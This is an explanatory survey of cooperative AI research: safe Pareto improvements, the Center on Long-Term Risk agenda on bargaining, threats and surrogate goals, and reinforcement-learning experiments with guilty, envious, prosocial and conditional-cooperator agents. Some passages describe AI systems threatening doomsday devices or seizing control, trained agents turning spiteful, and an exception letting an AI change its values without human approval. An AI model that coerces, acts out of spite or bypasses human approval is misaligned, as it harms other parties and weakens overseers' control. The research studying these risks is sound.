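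Each parliament must make its instruction conditional on the other's. Otherwise one country could send its army against a neighbour that had promised not to raise one. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if the players can submit programs that read each other, every safe Pareto improvement can be an equilibrium, provided that the default gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

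Sometimes only one side has to change its instructions. In one example, two robots share a resource. The first can steal from it, so the second guards it closely, and their owners get payoffs of 1 and 2. If the first robot's owner commits it to not stealing, the second robot has no reason to guard the resource, and both owners get 4. In a more complicated version, the robots also have to choose between two projects, and each owner has a favourite. The first owner then has to adjust her robot's payoffs as well, so that her promise not to steal doesn't change which project the robots are likely to choose.

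An owner who can commit before anyone else could bind her robot to the outcome that suits her best and leave the other owner to adapt. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this analysis is often right. But they argue that the other side may have committed to retaliate against such "commitment trickery", or may want a reputation for resisting it. People similarly reject insultingly low offers. On this account, the owner avoids harming the other side because doing so would be risky, even if she doesn't care about its welfare.

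### Getting both sides to agree

Later researchers have looked for safe improvements in more kinds of games. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2026), the players commit to act in the real game according to the result of a "token game", whose moves have no effect of their own, and then play the token game themselves. In their newer paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the players pay each other.

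One of their examples is a game of Chicken in which a crash gives each driver −9. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. She would never choose this on her own, but it produces the largest total, so both drivers can gain by agreeing to use it. Under the agreement, each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. If only the first driver writes "dare", the second concedes and the first pays her 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. The other payoffs also move halfway towards 5, so each driver gets 4 instead of 3 if both write "swerve", and −2 instead of −9 if both write "dare".

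But the drivers can't simply eliminate the crash. If both write "dare", each has to get −2 on average, which they can ensure by committing to a real crash in five out of twelve such cases. Making daring safe would change the game, and neither driver could then be sure of doing at least as well as before.

Without the option to concede, every outcome except the crash gives the drivers a total of 6, and payments between them no longer help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outside investor. The drivers agree never to crash, and to pay the investor 24 whenever both write "dare". Each driver still ends up with −9 in that case, so daring is as risky as before, but the money they lose now goes to the investor, who has paid for the chance of receiving it. If the drivers randomise as in the symmetric equilibrium, both write "dare" one time in 36. The investor's claim is then worth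 about 0.67, and selling it at that price raises the drivers' expected total from about 5.33 to 6.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, and found that allowing payments made safe improvements considerably more common and more valuable. Payments also tended to make safe improvements harder to agree on, because the players could argue about who should pay whom. If several safe improvements are available and each side insists on its favourite, the players face a new version of the original bargaining problem.

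Agents may also bargain harder once they know conflict will do them less damage. In the customer records example, the company might tell its agent to refuse half of all demands instead of a fifth, since refusing now does it no harm. The criminal's expected payoff from threatening the archive would then fall from 3.62 to 1.55. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses this problem in a later agenda on safe Pareto improvements, where it considers the condition that an agent's demands must be the same as if the other side had refused to take part.

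*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) takes a different approach, called renegotiation. Each agent begins with whatever strategy it would have used anyway. If the outcome is wasteful, the agents switch to one that is better for both. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary, agents with certain beliefs about each other will each choose to take part, and none will end up worse off than if it had given in completely. One of these beliefs is that agents who stay out won't bargain harder against those who take part. The organisation is still studying how much depends on this belief.

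The improved outcome may still be violent. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half the influence over those values, and the other demands 80 per cent and threatens to set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, both keep their demands but agree that if talks fail, each will try to seize control without using such devices. This is better for both of them than destruction, but the struggle could still harm anyone caught up in it.

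Oesterheld has also pointed out what he calls a gap in the justification for these methods. A safe improvement is better than the default, but a rational agent might have a third strategy that is better than both. In the desert example, a country that can make binding commitments could instead commit to demanding the oil. The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to close the gap with improvements that work whatever strategies the parties start from.

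The method leaves the parties' relative bargaining power unchanged, so they don't have to agree on what is fair. This avoids the problem that made careful commitments brittle. But a party that would have got a poor deal without the improvement may still get one with it.

The same reasoning can help an outsider who designs the game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who decides which game Alice and Bob will play. If the choice is between Chicken and a game that pays each of them $5, the better option depends on how they would play Chicken. But some pairs of games can be ranked without predicting how Alice and Bob will play them.

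### Agents and their human overseers

In the examples so far, the agents have been better strategists than their principals. In his section on "humans in the loop", Clifton considers AI agents that get their objectives from people. An agent might try to win its overseer's approval, imitate a person, or use someone's behaviour to infer what they want and then pursue it. Under all three methods, the agent's objectives depend on particular people, so it will care about the other side only if those people do.

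It may also acquire their bargaining habits. In experiments, people often settle on divisions that differ from the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. An agent that proposes a Nash division to someone who favors a different one could fail for the same reason as the two companies' agents. Clifton therefore wants experiments on how people respond to an artificial agent's commitments and when they believe them. He cites a study by Kai Quek in which people playing a war game fought much more often when commitments weren't enforceable.

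Clifton is particularly worried about powerful AI delegates that gather resources and provide security for the people who oversee them. Someone could threaten the delegate's own objectives, for instance by attacking its resources or its ability to keep its overseer alive and comfortable. Or they could threaten whatever the overseer values most, which Clifton thinks might be much worse. He hopes to steer threats towards the less harmful targets, which is also the purpose of a surrogate goal. He also suggests limiting contact between people and other people's delegates, and adding advice on crisis bargaining and surrogate goals to a manual for overseers.

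All of this advice is about protecting the overseer and avoiding waste. Clifton doesn't suggest that overseers teach their delegates to value the other side's welfare.

Human control can also get in the way of these methods. A criminal has no reason to threaten the worthless archive if a manager can order the agent to refuse. The company may therefore have to give the agent full control of the decision, which is hard for people who aren't sure they can trust their AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a related problem with a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. The rule is a sensible protection against misalignment, but it would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had killed everyone who could approve it. The organisation proposes an exception for surrogate goals when consulting a human is impossible.

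## The Center on Long-Term Risk agenda: where an outside aim enters

Clifton's peaceful bargaining strategies serve whatever goals the parties have, but the Center on Long-Term Risk, which published them, has a goal of its own. In the preface to the agenda's forum version, the Center says it wants to reduce "risks of astronomical suffering" from transformative AI. It suspects that some of the worst risks come from strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by people with AI assistance.

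Such a threat works only on someone who cares about others. Suppose a threatener can inflict a loss of 10 on outsiders and demands 5 from an agent for not doing so. An agent that gives the outsiders no weight has no reason to pay. One that gives their losses more than half the weight of its principal's money would rather pay than let them suffer. A loyal agent is vulnerable in the same way if its principal is an altruist. A designer who gives agents a wide concern for others therefore exposes them to more threats, unless the agents can resist threats or deflect them, for instance with surrogate goals.

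### A reason for research or an aim for agents?

The Center on Long-Term Risk chooses research questions out of a concern with suffering, but expects the answers to be useful to people with quite different moral views. A reader on the forum asked whether this concern also led to different technical goals. He imagined a developer of transformative AI who wants to spread factory farming into space, and whom some ethical views would exclude from a coalition. Clifton replied that the focus on suffering affects priorities within AI safety, but that he had tried to choose research directions that people without this focus would also find valuable.

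The reader's example shows that the method can fail to serve the motive. Suppose the farming developer and a rival each gain 5 by dividing up territory instead of fighting over it, and animals then lose 100 from the farming. The division is a Pareto improvement for the two developers, so agents skilled in peaceful bargaining would agree to it. Clifton's two conditions for a peaceful bargaining strategy don't rule it out, because the animals aren't parties to the bargain. Their suffering would count in the negotiation only if one of the principals cared about it.

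In a comment on the same Center on Long-Term Risk post, Rohin Shah wrote that an AI system indifferent to people would have little reason to make them suffer. Conflict and threats could give it a reason, so he thought the agenda made sense for someone who considers extreme suffering far worse than any other outcome. He expected people with other priorities to do more good through different technical safety research.

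### Dominance and commitment

The outside aim is easier to see in the agenda's section on strategy, where Clifton says that a single dominant actor is preferable at first sight to a wide distribution of power because it lowers the chance of conflict. The parties themselves may disagree. Suppose two developers share power and get 50 each, with a 10 per cent chance of a war that leaves each with −100. Each has an expected payoff of 35. If one becomes dominant, it gets 100 and the other gets 0, so the weaker developer prefers to share power despite the risk of war. Someone whose main concern is to prevent the war prefers dominance. From this planner perspective, the best outcome could be one that a party would fight to avoid.

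Clifton qualifies the point by noting that dominance reduces conflict only after someone has achieved it, and that research in international relations gives a more complicated picture of which distributions of power are safe. If the race for dominance carried a 30 per cent chance of the same war, even two developers with equal chances of winning would expect only 5 each from it, compared with 35 from sharing power. He also asks whether policies to concentrate AI capabilities could avoid encouraging an arms race. A dominant actor might also cause suffering without any conflict. The preface lists malevolence as a separate source of risk, outside the agenda's scope.

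Clifton has similar doubts about his own field, because a better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more effective and more common. In the earlier example of the customer records, a new commitment device could let the criminal collect 5 without destroying anything. The total payoff would stay at 0, but the company would be worse off. Clifton notes that the law enforces contracts but typically doesn't let a threatener arrange to be locked up for failing to carry out his threat, and he asks what would happen if people could make any commitment they liked. He also warns that naive use of idealised models of rationality may do more harm than good, as critics say it did in some Cold War strategy.

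These are judgements about what researchers and governments should promote, and none requires an agent to value the other side's welfare. In a March 2021 update, however, the Center on Long-Term Risk comes closer to proposing an aim for the agents themselves. It points out that a misaligned agent may have no motivation to use good bargaining methods, and might even value harming others as an end in itself. It therefore wants agents to be motivated to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation even if they are misaligned in other ways.

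The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that training could make agents spiteful, meaning willing to accept losses in order to harm others, for reasons similar to those suggested for the evolution of spite in humans. For example, an agent that often gains by punishing others, or by showing that it will accept losses to win a dispute, might come to value the harm itself. The aim of avoiding spite wouldn't have to come from any principal, but it is much weaker than concern for everyone, because designers can remove an agent's spite without giving it any goodwill.

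### What the learning agents maximise

In his section on contemporary AI, Clifton sketches the framework mentioned at the start, in which the parties agree on a welfare function, jointly maximise it and punish deviations. The main methods he draws on train a "cooperative policy", a rule for choosing actions, to maximise the sum of both players' rewards, and a second policy to use against a partner who defects. The agent therefore pursues a shared objective only while its partner appears to be doing the same.

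The methods differ in how they detect defection. In one by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, the agent compares its partner's actions with those of the cooperative policy. In another by the same researchers, the agent can't see its partner's actions, so it checks whether its own rewards are lower than cooperation would produce. A third trains a model to estimate the probability that the partner is cooperating.

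An agent that checks its rewards must tolerate some bad luck, and a partner can exploit that tolerance. In Clifton's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 0 while the other player gets −3. A partner who defects one round in ten lowers the agent's average from −1 to −1.2 and raises its own to −0.9. If the agent tolerates a shortfall of 0.25 in its average, it never responds.

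In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), by contrast, the agents have no shared objective. Each agent maximises its own return, but takes into account how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. It may learn to cooperate because this teaches the other agent to cooperate as well.

In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) used the first pattern to build an agent for cases where both agents keep learning after deployment. They trained its cooperative policy on the sum of the two agents' rewards and its punishment policy on the negative of the other agent's reward. Neither policy aims only at the reward of the agent's own principal.

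The principal's self-interest matters earlier, when it chooses which agent to deploy. Clifton and Riché look for a "learning equilibrium", in which no principal could gain by deploying a different learning algorithm, and want one that is also optimal under a welfare function. In his 2020 essay on deployment, Clifton similarly treats the agents as moves in a game between their developers, and he calls an equilibrium in that game "a self-enforcing contract". A selfish principal can therefore have good reason to deploy an agent that maximises the sum, provided the agent also punishes.

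In the experiments, the agent tests at the end of each 20-round episode whether its partner's actions fit those of a cooperative learner. If they don't, the agent punishes the partner for one episode. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a partner that defects for a whole episode gains 20. If the agent detects this and then defects for an episode, the partner loses at least 20 compared with mutual cooperation. The punishment only just cancels the gain, so the partner comes out ahead if the agent misses any defection.

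Clifton and Riché also built an opponent that knows the test's threshold and defects whenever it predicts that the test won't detect it. In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins, the two players' payoffs, averaged over ten runs, still converged to the cooperative level, apparently because the opponent came to expect punishment. The evidence covers two small games, and in the March 2021 update Clifton doubted that the algorithm would apply much to the real world. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, called a welfare-optimal learning equilibrium "the ideal solution concept", but the later version calls it only "appealing".

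Clifton also asks which decision theory a learning agent follows, because some decision theories can lead agents to cooperate without a shared objective or punishment. In an example based on Douglas Hofstadter's work, 20 people each choose between giving every other participant $2 and taking $5 for themselves. They can't communicate, and each cares only about their own money. Each gets $38 if everyone gives, but only $5 if everyone takes. Someone who regards their own choice as evidence of what others who reason similarly will choose may therefore give.

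The connection can be quite weak. Giving is better if it makes each of the other 19 people at least about 13 percentage points more likely to give, since 19 × $2 × 0.13 is about $5. An altruist who saw no such connection would give if they valued a dollar for someone else at more than about 13 cents of their own. In this game, believing in the connection has the same effect as altruism. But Clifton presents the belief as a subject for research, and the people in Hofstadter's game have no concern for each other.

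### Bargaining over the welfare function

Every method with a shared objective depends on the parties agreeing on that objective. Suppose two companies, A and B, must choose one of three outcomes and get nothing if they fail to agree. The table shows each outcome's score under three welfare functions, first in the companies' original units and then with B's payoffs doubled.

| Outcome (A, B) | Sum | Product | Minimum | Sum, B doubled | Product, B doubled | Minimum, B doubled |
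|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 24 | 4 |
| 3.5, 3.5 | 7 | 12.25 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 3.5 |
| 2, 5 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |

In the original units, the first outcome has the highest sum, while the second has the highest product and the highest minimum. Maximizing the sum gives company A 6 and company B 2, while maximizing either the product or the minimum gives each company 3.5. Each company can defend the outcome it prefers with a respectable principle, so to agree on a welfare function they have to settle the same conflict the function was supposed to settle.

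The payoff units also matter. Doubling B's payoffs doesn't change what B wants, but the sum now favours B's best outcome and the minimum favours A's. Only the product gives the same answer as before. A company that agrees to maximise the sum therefore still has reason to exaggerate how much it cares about the outcome.

The product's own weakness is that it depends on the disagreement point. If A could get 1 without an agreement, its gains from the first two outcomes would be 5 and 2.5. The products would be 10 and 8.75, so the first outcome would win. Clifton suggests setting this point either at what a party can guarantee itself against a hostile opponent or at an estimate of how the agents would do if they learned independently. These methods may give different figures, so the parties could end up bargaining over the method too.

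Tossing a fair coin between the first and third outcomes gives A an average of 4 and B an average of 3.5, which is better for A than the even split and no worse for B. But both companies have to accept the result of the toss, and A would still rather have the first outcome for certain.

### Agents trained to different standards

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when designers don't settle this question in advance. Clifton and Allan Dafoe were both co-authors, so the study connects the two founding agendas. In its scenario, companies train negotiating agents separately and then deploy them without coordinating. Agents trained on inconsistent welfare functions have what Stastny and colleagues call a normative disagreement.

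Their simplest example is a game in which two people want to go to a concert together but disagree about the music. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each. If they go to different concerts, both get 0. Bach gives the higher total, and Stravinsky gives the higher minimum. Tossing a fair coin to choose the concert gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which has the highest product. Neither player gains by leaving the other to go to a different concert, so this is not a social dilemma like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Any failure comes from the players aiming at different outcomes.

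Welfare functions still help by ruling out unreasonable demands. Stastny and colleagues compare payoffs of 15 and 10 with payoffs of 1 and 11. The second player prefers 1 and 11, but no impartial welfare function would select it. In a symmetric game, where each player could have been in the other's position, every impartial function selects the same fair coin toss, if one is available. The difficulty is greatest in asymmetric games, where several answers are reasonable.

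They compared four games. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, are social dilemmas with one obvious cooperative outcome. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 if the coin is their colour. The other two were the repeated concert game and a new coin game with asymmetric bargaining. In the new game, the players can take a shared coin only by stepping on it together, which gives the highest total reward but benefits one of them more. There is also a second coin that only the player who gains less can take, so a fairer arrangement lets that player take it from time to time.

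Stastny and colleagues trained some agents with LOLA and others with a tit-for-tat method adapted from Lerer and Peysakhovich's. The tit-for-tat method can use any welfare function, and they used two: the sum of payoffs, and that sum minus a penalty for inequality. They then paired agents from the same training run ("self-play") and from different runs ("cross-play").

In the social dilemmas, agents from different runs typically cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse than in self-play if they shared a welfare function and much worse if they didn't. LOLA agents had no explicit welfare function, but in the concert game, agents from different runs had often settled on different concerts and so failed to meet.

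Stastny and colleagues report scores for the tit-for-tat agents in the new coin game. A score of 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two functions, and 0 is complete failure. An agent in the "either" row or column can switch between the functions.

| One player's standard | Other player: sum | Other player: sum with inequality penalty | Other player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
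| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Sum with inequality penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two mismatched pairs scored 0.12 and 0.92, so only one of the mismatches did serious harm. This is probably because the shared coin favours one player. If the other player aims for more equality, it sometimes takes the second coin, and a partner trained on the sum treats this as defection and punishes it. Stastny and colleagues observed agents punishing behaviour that served a different impartial standard. When the roles are reversed, the player who gains less is trained on the sum, so it has no reason to take the second coin.

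This result is a problem for the prosocial design, because both agents in the worst pair were trained to cooperate on an objective that gives weight to both players, and they still almost completely failed to cooperate. More concern for each other wouldn't have helped unless it also led them to the same view of fairness. Mutual-gains agents have the same problem, and each also has an incentive to support whichever standard of fairness gives its own principal more.

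The evidence has limits. In the concert game, the researchers discarded training runs if agents trained on the sum learned the egalitarian outcome instead. In the new coin game, LOLA mostly produced egalitarian agents, and the ones the researchers classified as utilitarian differed only slightly from these. All the agents knew each other's rewards. Real principals may hide or exaggerate theirs, which would allow the trick with the doubled payoffs.

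### The cost of flexibility

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a "norm-adaptive" agent, which accepts a set of welfare functions instead of one. If it sees that its partner is following a different function from that set, it picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the accepted functions. In the concert game, two agents that both accept Bach and Stravinsky but start out apart have an even chance of matching each time they choose again, so on average they miss each other twice before they agree. In the experiments, coordination failed only when the agents' sets had no function in common. In the table above, the worst score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when the player trained on the sum was made flexible in this way.

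But flexibility makes an agent exploitable, because a flexible agent always ends up following the standard of an agent that has a single fixed one. Each principal therefore has to decide before deployment how flexible its agent should be. Suppose the first principal's fixed standard is Bach, the second's is Stravinsky, and two flexible agents settle on each equally often. Ignoring the early rounds while flexible agents adjust, the average payoffs are as follows.

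| First principal's agent | Second principal's agent: fixed | Second principal's agent: flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a game of Chicken. Each principal wants a fixed agent if the other's is flexible, and a flexible agent if the other's is fixed. In the mixed equilibrium, each chooses a fixed agent a third of the time, so in one case out of nine both agents are fixed and never cooperate. The principals' expected payoffs are then about 2.67 and 1.33, less than the 3 and 1.5 they would get with two flexible agents. Stastny and colleagues say that accepting more standards leaves both players at least as well off. In this example that is true against a fixed partner, but against a flexible one it lowers the first principal's payoff by 1 and the second's by 0.5.

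They also show that the trade-off extends beyond their algorithm. Suppose the first agent follows its part of the Bach equilibrium and the second follows its part of the Stravinsky equilibrium. The first can't get more than 2, because otherwise it would gain by deviating from the Stravinsky equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second can't get more than 1. To do better against partners with other standards, agents must give up the protection of an equilibrium, which leaves them open to exploitation.

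Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, also found an unavoidable trade-off between promoting cooperation and resisting exploitation, but they didn't consider it severe. They argue that an agent can earn exponentially large returns from cooperation while risking only a small amount. For example, if each successful round doubled the stake, one cent would grow to $10.24 after ten rounds, and a partner who cheated at the start could take only the cent. Small stakes protect an agent while it finds out whether its partner will cooperate, but they don't help two willing partners agree on which concert to attend.

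The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI developers could coordinate on the standards their agents use in bargaining. A developer whose customers usually do better when agents maximise the sum of their payoffs would have reason to argue for that standard, so the developers would face the same bargaining problem as their agents, though they could start on it before deploying anything. The Center has also proposed ways for agents to agree first on a common model of their situation, including what each side knows. This would reduce disputes about the payoffs, but the Center acknowledges that agents could still make incompatible commitments about how to divide the gains.

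## What the agents in the experiments were trained to maximise

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. The agendas could leave open whose welfare an agent should serve, but experimenters had to specify this in the reward formula. Four of the eight people who wrote "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" had already built agents whose rewards depended on how other players fared. Clifton drew on other laboratories' methods, in which agents decide whether to cooperate based on how their partners behave.

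None of these experiments has principals, but the points a game awards can represent what a principal would receive. Designers can add their own reward to these points and train the agent to maximise the total. If the added reward gives weight to other players' points, the agent may give up some of its principal's points so that the others get more.

The main experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and used small neural networks trained from scratch on simple games. They are evidence of what researchers were trying to build at the time, but only weak evidence of how current systems behave.

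### Guilt and envy

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took their reward from a model of human fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Besides Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, the authors included Kevin McKee and Thore Graepel, so half of the "Open Problems" group worked on it. The agent's reward is:

own points − α × (average lead of the others over the agent) − β × (average lead of the agent over the others)

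A player who isn't ahead counts as having a lead of zero. The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, an agent with guilt but no envy cooperates with a cooperator if β is above 0.25. Defecting would put it 2 points ahead, so it would get 1.5 − 2β, which is less than the 1 it gets by cooperating. It still defects against a defector, since it is never ahead there and guilt doesn't reduce its payoff.

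In longer games, players earn points at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running scores that fade over time. They got their strongest results with a β of only 0.05. This small weight can matter because a lead lasts for many steps. If 95 per cent of the score carried over from one step to the next, a lead of one apple would reduce the agent's reward by 0.05, then 0.0475, and so on, for a total of 1, the apple's full value.

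The agents played two five-player games in which a player earns a point for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back once players have stripped an area. In both games, a player can give up 1 point to make another player lose 50. Agents trained only on their own points failed to cooperate in either game.

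Guilt solved the dilemma in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned and the group collected many apples. Envy had no effect there but worked well in Harvest, where a single envious agent could keep the harvest sustainable by fining players who took too much. With α at 5, the strongest setting, fining can immediately leave the envious agent better off. Suppose one player is 10 points ahead of it and the other three are level with it. Envy reduces the agent's reward by 12.5 at that step (5 × 10 ÷ 4). If it fines the leader, the leader is no longer ahead and the agent loses only 4.75, which is 1 point for issuing the fine and 3.75 for falling 1 point behind the other three. The group lost huge numbers of points to these fines.

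In a small side experiment, an envious agent could press a button that removed a richer player's remaining apples. It did so although it gained no apples itself, which is hardly prosocial and is close to the spite that the Center on Long-Term Risk later wanted to keep out of agents. In a similar test, guilty agents gave apples away, even when this could only reduce their own supply.

A guilty agent can do badly for its principal when others are selfish. In a simplified model of a large group, given in an appendix to the paper, guilt outweighs the immediate gain from defecting once the share of cooperators exceeds 1 divided by the weight on guilt. With a weight of 2, more than half the group must be cooperating. This threshold can be applied roughly to five players. If one is selfish, a guilty player who is tempted to defect sees three others cooperating, or 60 per cent of the group, so it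 keeps cooperating and the selfish player benefits from its work. If two are selfish, the figure is 40 per cent and cooperation breaks down.

Hughes and colleagues tested mixed groups and acknowledged that their guilty agents were "quite exploitable", because guilt worked only when most of the group had it. They measured outcomes for the group, such as total points, equality and sustainability, which show when cooperation fails but not how much a guilty agent's own side loses to a selfish player.

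### Agents with a preferred division

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a preference about how points are divided. Hughes and Leibo were co-authors again. The method expresses the division as an angle:

actual angle = arctan (average points of the others ÷ own points)

reward = own points − w × (distance between the actual angle and the agent's target angle)

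A target of 0° means that the agent gets all the points, 45° means an equal division, and 90° means that the others get everything. If an agent has 3 points and the others average 1, the angle is about 18°, which is about 27° from a 45° target. The distance is the same if they have 30 and 10. The added term therefore depends on how the points are divided, not on how many there are. The agent is rewarded for a larger amount only through its own points, so its objective is quite different from maximising the group's total.

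The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table shows average group totals, with equality in brackets, where 1 means that everyone received the same amount.

| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
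|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Varied, averaging 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Agents that wanted an equal division did little better than selfish ones. Complete altruists produced far more, but most of it went to a few agents who specialised in taking, since agents could only give if others took. Varied populations avoided much of this inequality. Across all the populations, the median agent got 27.8 points in varied HarvestPatch populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the figures were 14.4 and 4.2. However, the researchers chose the weight w by seeing what worked best for complete altruists, which may have favoured populations with high targets.

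In the one varied population examined more closely in each game, agents with higher targets left more apples to regrow and cleaned up more waste, but they ended up with a smaller share of the points, which matters to a principal. In HarvestPatch, each extra degree in an agent's target was associated with about 1.5 extra degrees in the actual division of points. On that estimate, a target 10° higher could move an agent from equality, at 45°, to 60°, where the others average 1.7 times as many points as it does.

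These partners were fairly altruistic, with targets averaging 75°. McKee and colleagues did not measure what a strongly prosocial agent earns when paired with thoroughly selfish ones. They did quote an older observation from social psychology that, in many games, a person whose partner acts to benefit him does better by looking after himself than by returning the favour.

### Caring about a partner for the principal's sake

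Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer, then at Facebook AI Research, had a more commercial reason for making an agent prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked how someone who controls only one of the agents could improve its payoff. They trained it on a weighted average:

reward = (1 − α) × own points + α × partner's points

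In their experiments α was either 0 or 0.5. They avoided higher values because an agent that gives its partner's reward more weight than its own may accept a loss that also lowers their combined reward.

Their basic game gives each hunter 2 if both hunt the stag and 1 to anyone who forages. Suppose a lone hunter gets −2. A selfish agent then hunts only if it is at least 75 per cent confident that its partner will. With α at 0.5, the threshold falls to 37.5 per cent. If both agents are selfish and start out 50 per cent confident, they forage, become more pessimistic and never hunt. If one is prosocial instead, it begins by hunting, and its partner sees this and becomes more confident. If the partner's confidence passes 75 per cent before the prosocial agent's falls below 37.5 per cent, both end up hunting and each gets 2 instead of 1.

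The prosocial agent's principal gains in this example even though the partner is selfish throughout. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either player more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair reaches the good outcome. In simulations of the basic game, one prosocial agent worked almost as well as two.

The benefit was less reliable in other games. Making one agent prosocial helped a great deal when it was at the centre of a star-shaped network of five, but had little effect when every agent was connected to every other. In a group project whose success depended on the least hard-working member, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly. A single prosocial agent also achieved little in a grid version of the Stag Hunt, where the stag chases the nearest player. An agent exploring at random is likely to meet the stag alone and learn to avoid it.

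The prosocial agent's advantage depends on its partner adapting. If the partner will forage whatever happens, the prosocial agent loses points while it learns this, and a selfish agent would have served its principal better. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledged this. They also warned that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, though their experiments used only games like the Stag Hunt.

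### Conditional cooperators

In another paper from that year, *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built one of the agents that Clifton later drew on. They trained its cooperative policy to maximise the sum of the players' points and its defecting policy to maximise each player's own points.

The agent begins by cooperating. Whenever its partner departs from the cooperative policy, the agent simulates the rest of the game with and without that departure to estimate how much the partner gains from it. It keeps a running total of these gains. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperation. If the partner earns 0.1 points less per turn under mutual defection than under cooperation, a gain of 1 point leads to a little over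 10 turns of punishment.

They tested it in the Coin Game described earlier. The table gives the average score of the agent named on the left.

| Agent | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner is a conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Always defects | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| Conditional cooperator | 69 | −14 | 63 |

This experiment directly measures how a selfish partner affects each principal. Against a defector, the conditional cooperator scores 16 points less than another defector would, and the unconditional cooperator scores 58 points less. The order was the same in an altered version of the video game Pong. The partner also has reason to cooperate with the conditional cooperator, since it gets 65 points by always cooperating and only 32 by always defecting.

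But a purely loyal designer would not always choose the conditional agent. If partners were split equally among the three kinds, the defector would average about 48 points and the conditional cooperator about 39, because the defector takes so much from partners who never retaliate. If no partner cooperated unconditionally, the conditional agent would do better than the defector if more than about 34 per cent of partners were also conditional cooperators.

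The conditional cooperator's advantage is clearer when its partner can learn. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new, selfish agent against each of the fixed agents. It learned to exploit the unconditional cooperator and to cooperate with the conditional one. The researchers concluded that a designer who cares only about their own agent's payoff can do better with a conditional cooperator than with a purely greedy agent.

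Judging the partner correctly mattered as much as being willing to punish. A stricter agent that defected permanently after any departure from its own version of cooperation scored only 2 against a copy of itself, no better than two defectors, because it counted harmless differences in play as defection. The more tolerant agent checked whether the partner had gained anything, so it could accept a different way of reaching the same result.

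Lerer and Peysakhovich used the sum of points as the cooperative objective because their games were symmetric. They said that a designer could replace it with another objective, such as one that penalises inequality, without changing the rest of the method. They did not address how the parties should choose that objective, a question that became the subject of the later study of normative disagreement.

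### Shaping a partner's learning

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the method described earlier in which agents keep a selfish reward but take each other's learning into account. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy θ₁ to raise its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating its partner's policy θ₂ as fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it usually learns to defect.

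A LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) agent adjusts its policy parameters, θ₁, to increase the return it expects after its partner's next learning step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). Here θ₂ stands for the partner's parameters, and Δθ₂ is the step the partner would take if it were an ordinary learner maximising only its own return. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the LOLA agent can look for behaviour that leads its partner to learn something useful to the LOLA agent.

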